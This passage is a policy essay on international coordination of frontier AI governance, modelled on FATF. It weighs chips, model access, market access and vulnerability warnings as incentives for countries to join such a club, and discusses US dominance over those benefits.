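Cloud computing may offer the closest parallel with banking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes FATF as a good model for coordinating national rules that make cloud providers identify their customers. Providers would check who was renting enough chips to train a frontier model, much as banks check who their account holders are. Foreign reviewers would then check that each government enforced the rule, which would not require a treaty. Australia and Singapore could take part even without a frontier developer, because both have data centres.

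A club would still need a benefit to reserve for its members. There are four main candidates.

Developers and the US government control access to models. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that the administration approves releases. Withholding a model helps if the recipient would misuse it or let it leak. But withholding one to punish a government for weak laws could easily make people less safe, because defenders would suffer more than attackers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more generally that restricting access to models may undermine safety.

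Access is also a poor incentive if nobody knows how to earn it. The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) quotes John Coleman, a lawyer at an American free speech organisation, who asked what factors the administration was using. Unlike Côte d'Ivoire, the countries that lost Fable 5 in June had no written plan to complete.

The United States controls most exports of advanced AI chips, though it relies on foreign factories and equipment. Chips are probably the strongest inducement for other countries to adopt the rules, because developers need each new generation to keep up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that governments would therefore adopt rules to keep their supply. Withholding chips could improve safety by preventing frontier training in places with no oversight. Unlike withholding a model, it would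 not immediately take a tool away from defenders. But it could also hold back hospitals and universities that don't intend to train frontier models, and it gives excluded countries more reason to buy from China. The same proposal says that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, might resent such limits.

Governments could soften this by offering chips as well as withholding them. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes that the United States and its allies combine safety rules and limits on proliferation with a promise to share the benefits of AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that development banks and other funds should pay for chips with built-in controls for use in public health, farming and education. Poor countries would then have a reason to join other than fear of punishment.

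Every government controls access to its own market, so market access is the main benefit that countries other than the United States could withhold. They could present the arrangement as a convenience, because with mutual recognition one set of tests would be enough for every member country. Companies would then have a reason to press their governments to join, as banks do in finance. Closing the market to untested models would improve safety if developers responded by testing them, and most would for a market as large as the EU. A smaller group of countries might lose the models instead. A ban also would not stop attacks on member countries from abroad.

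Developers usually learn of a problem first, and their own government often learns next. In July the White House launched a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with cyber vulnerabilities that AI finds. Withholding warnings about such problems from countries outside the group would nearly always harm safety. If Kenya did not hear about a flaw in software that Canada also uses, criminals could break into Kenyan systems and attack Canadian ones from there. The group could reserve technical details for members that keep them secure, but it should send everyone at least a short notice with instructions for fixing the flaw.

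Access to markets and chips therefore looks like a better reward for accepting rules than access to models or warnings. Sharing warnings is still a good reason to cooperate, because countries that receive them are more likely to report what they find.

### When one member controls most of the benefits

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) considers bodies for trade, aviation and shipping and concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy them. One difficulty is speed, because developers released several generations of models in the two years FATF took to list, monitor and clear Côte d'Ivoire. Another is that a person who has downloaded a model can run it without telling anyone, whereas banks keep records of payments.

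The biggest difference is that the United States can withhold frontier AI models and most advanced chips by itself, whereas in 1989 no single country controlled access to the world's banks. The dollar gave the United States the most weight, but London, Zurich, Tokyo and Luxembourg were also important. The founders needed one another because money could have moved through any of these centres that ignored a rule. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), and did not consult any group of countries.

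An American-led club could pressure Singapore or Australia much more easily than it could pressure the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" under which only a small group of US allies would get the most advanced AI. Australia would certainly be in that group, as a member of Five Eyes, but Singapore might not be. Neither country has a frontier model to withhold if the United States breaks a promise.

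The record of the older clubs gives some reason for concern. The United States reinterpreted the missile guidelines when it wanted to sell drones. A poor review from FATF helped persuade Congress to pass a law requiring companies to disclose their owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

Still, the United States keeps accepting these reviews. FATF adopted its latest report on the country in October and was due to publish it in December. American banks benefit when foreign banks follow similar rules, which gives the US government a reason to let outsiders examine its own system. An AI club would need to offer the United States a comparable benefit. One possibility is a single set of tests that American developers could use in every member's market, in return for regular reviews of how the US government oversees those developers and when it cuts off foreign users.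 The EU, Japan, Britain and Canada would have to agree on the tests first, because American companies would gain little if each member kept its own.
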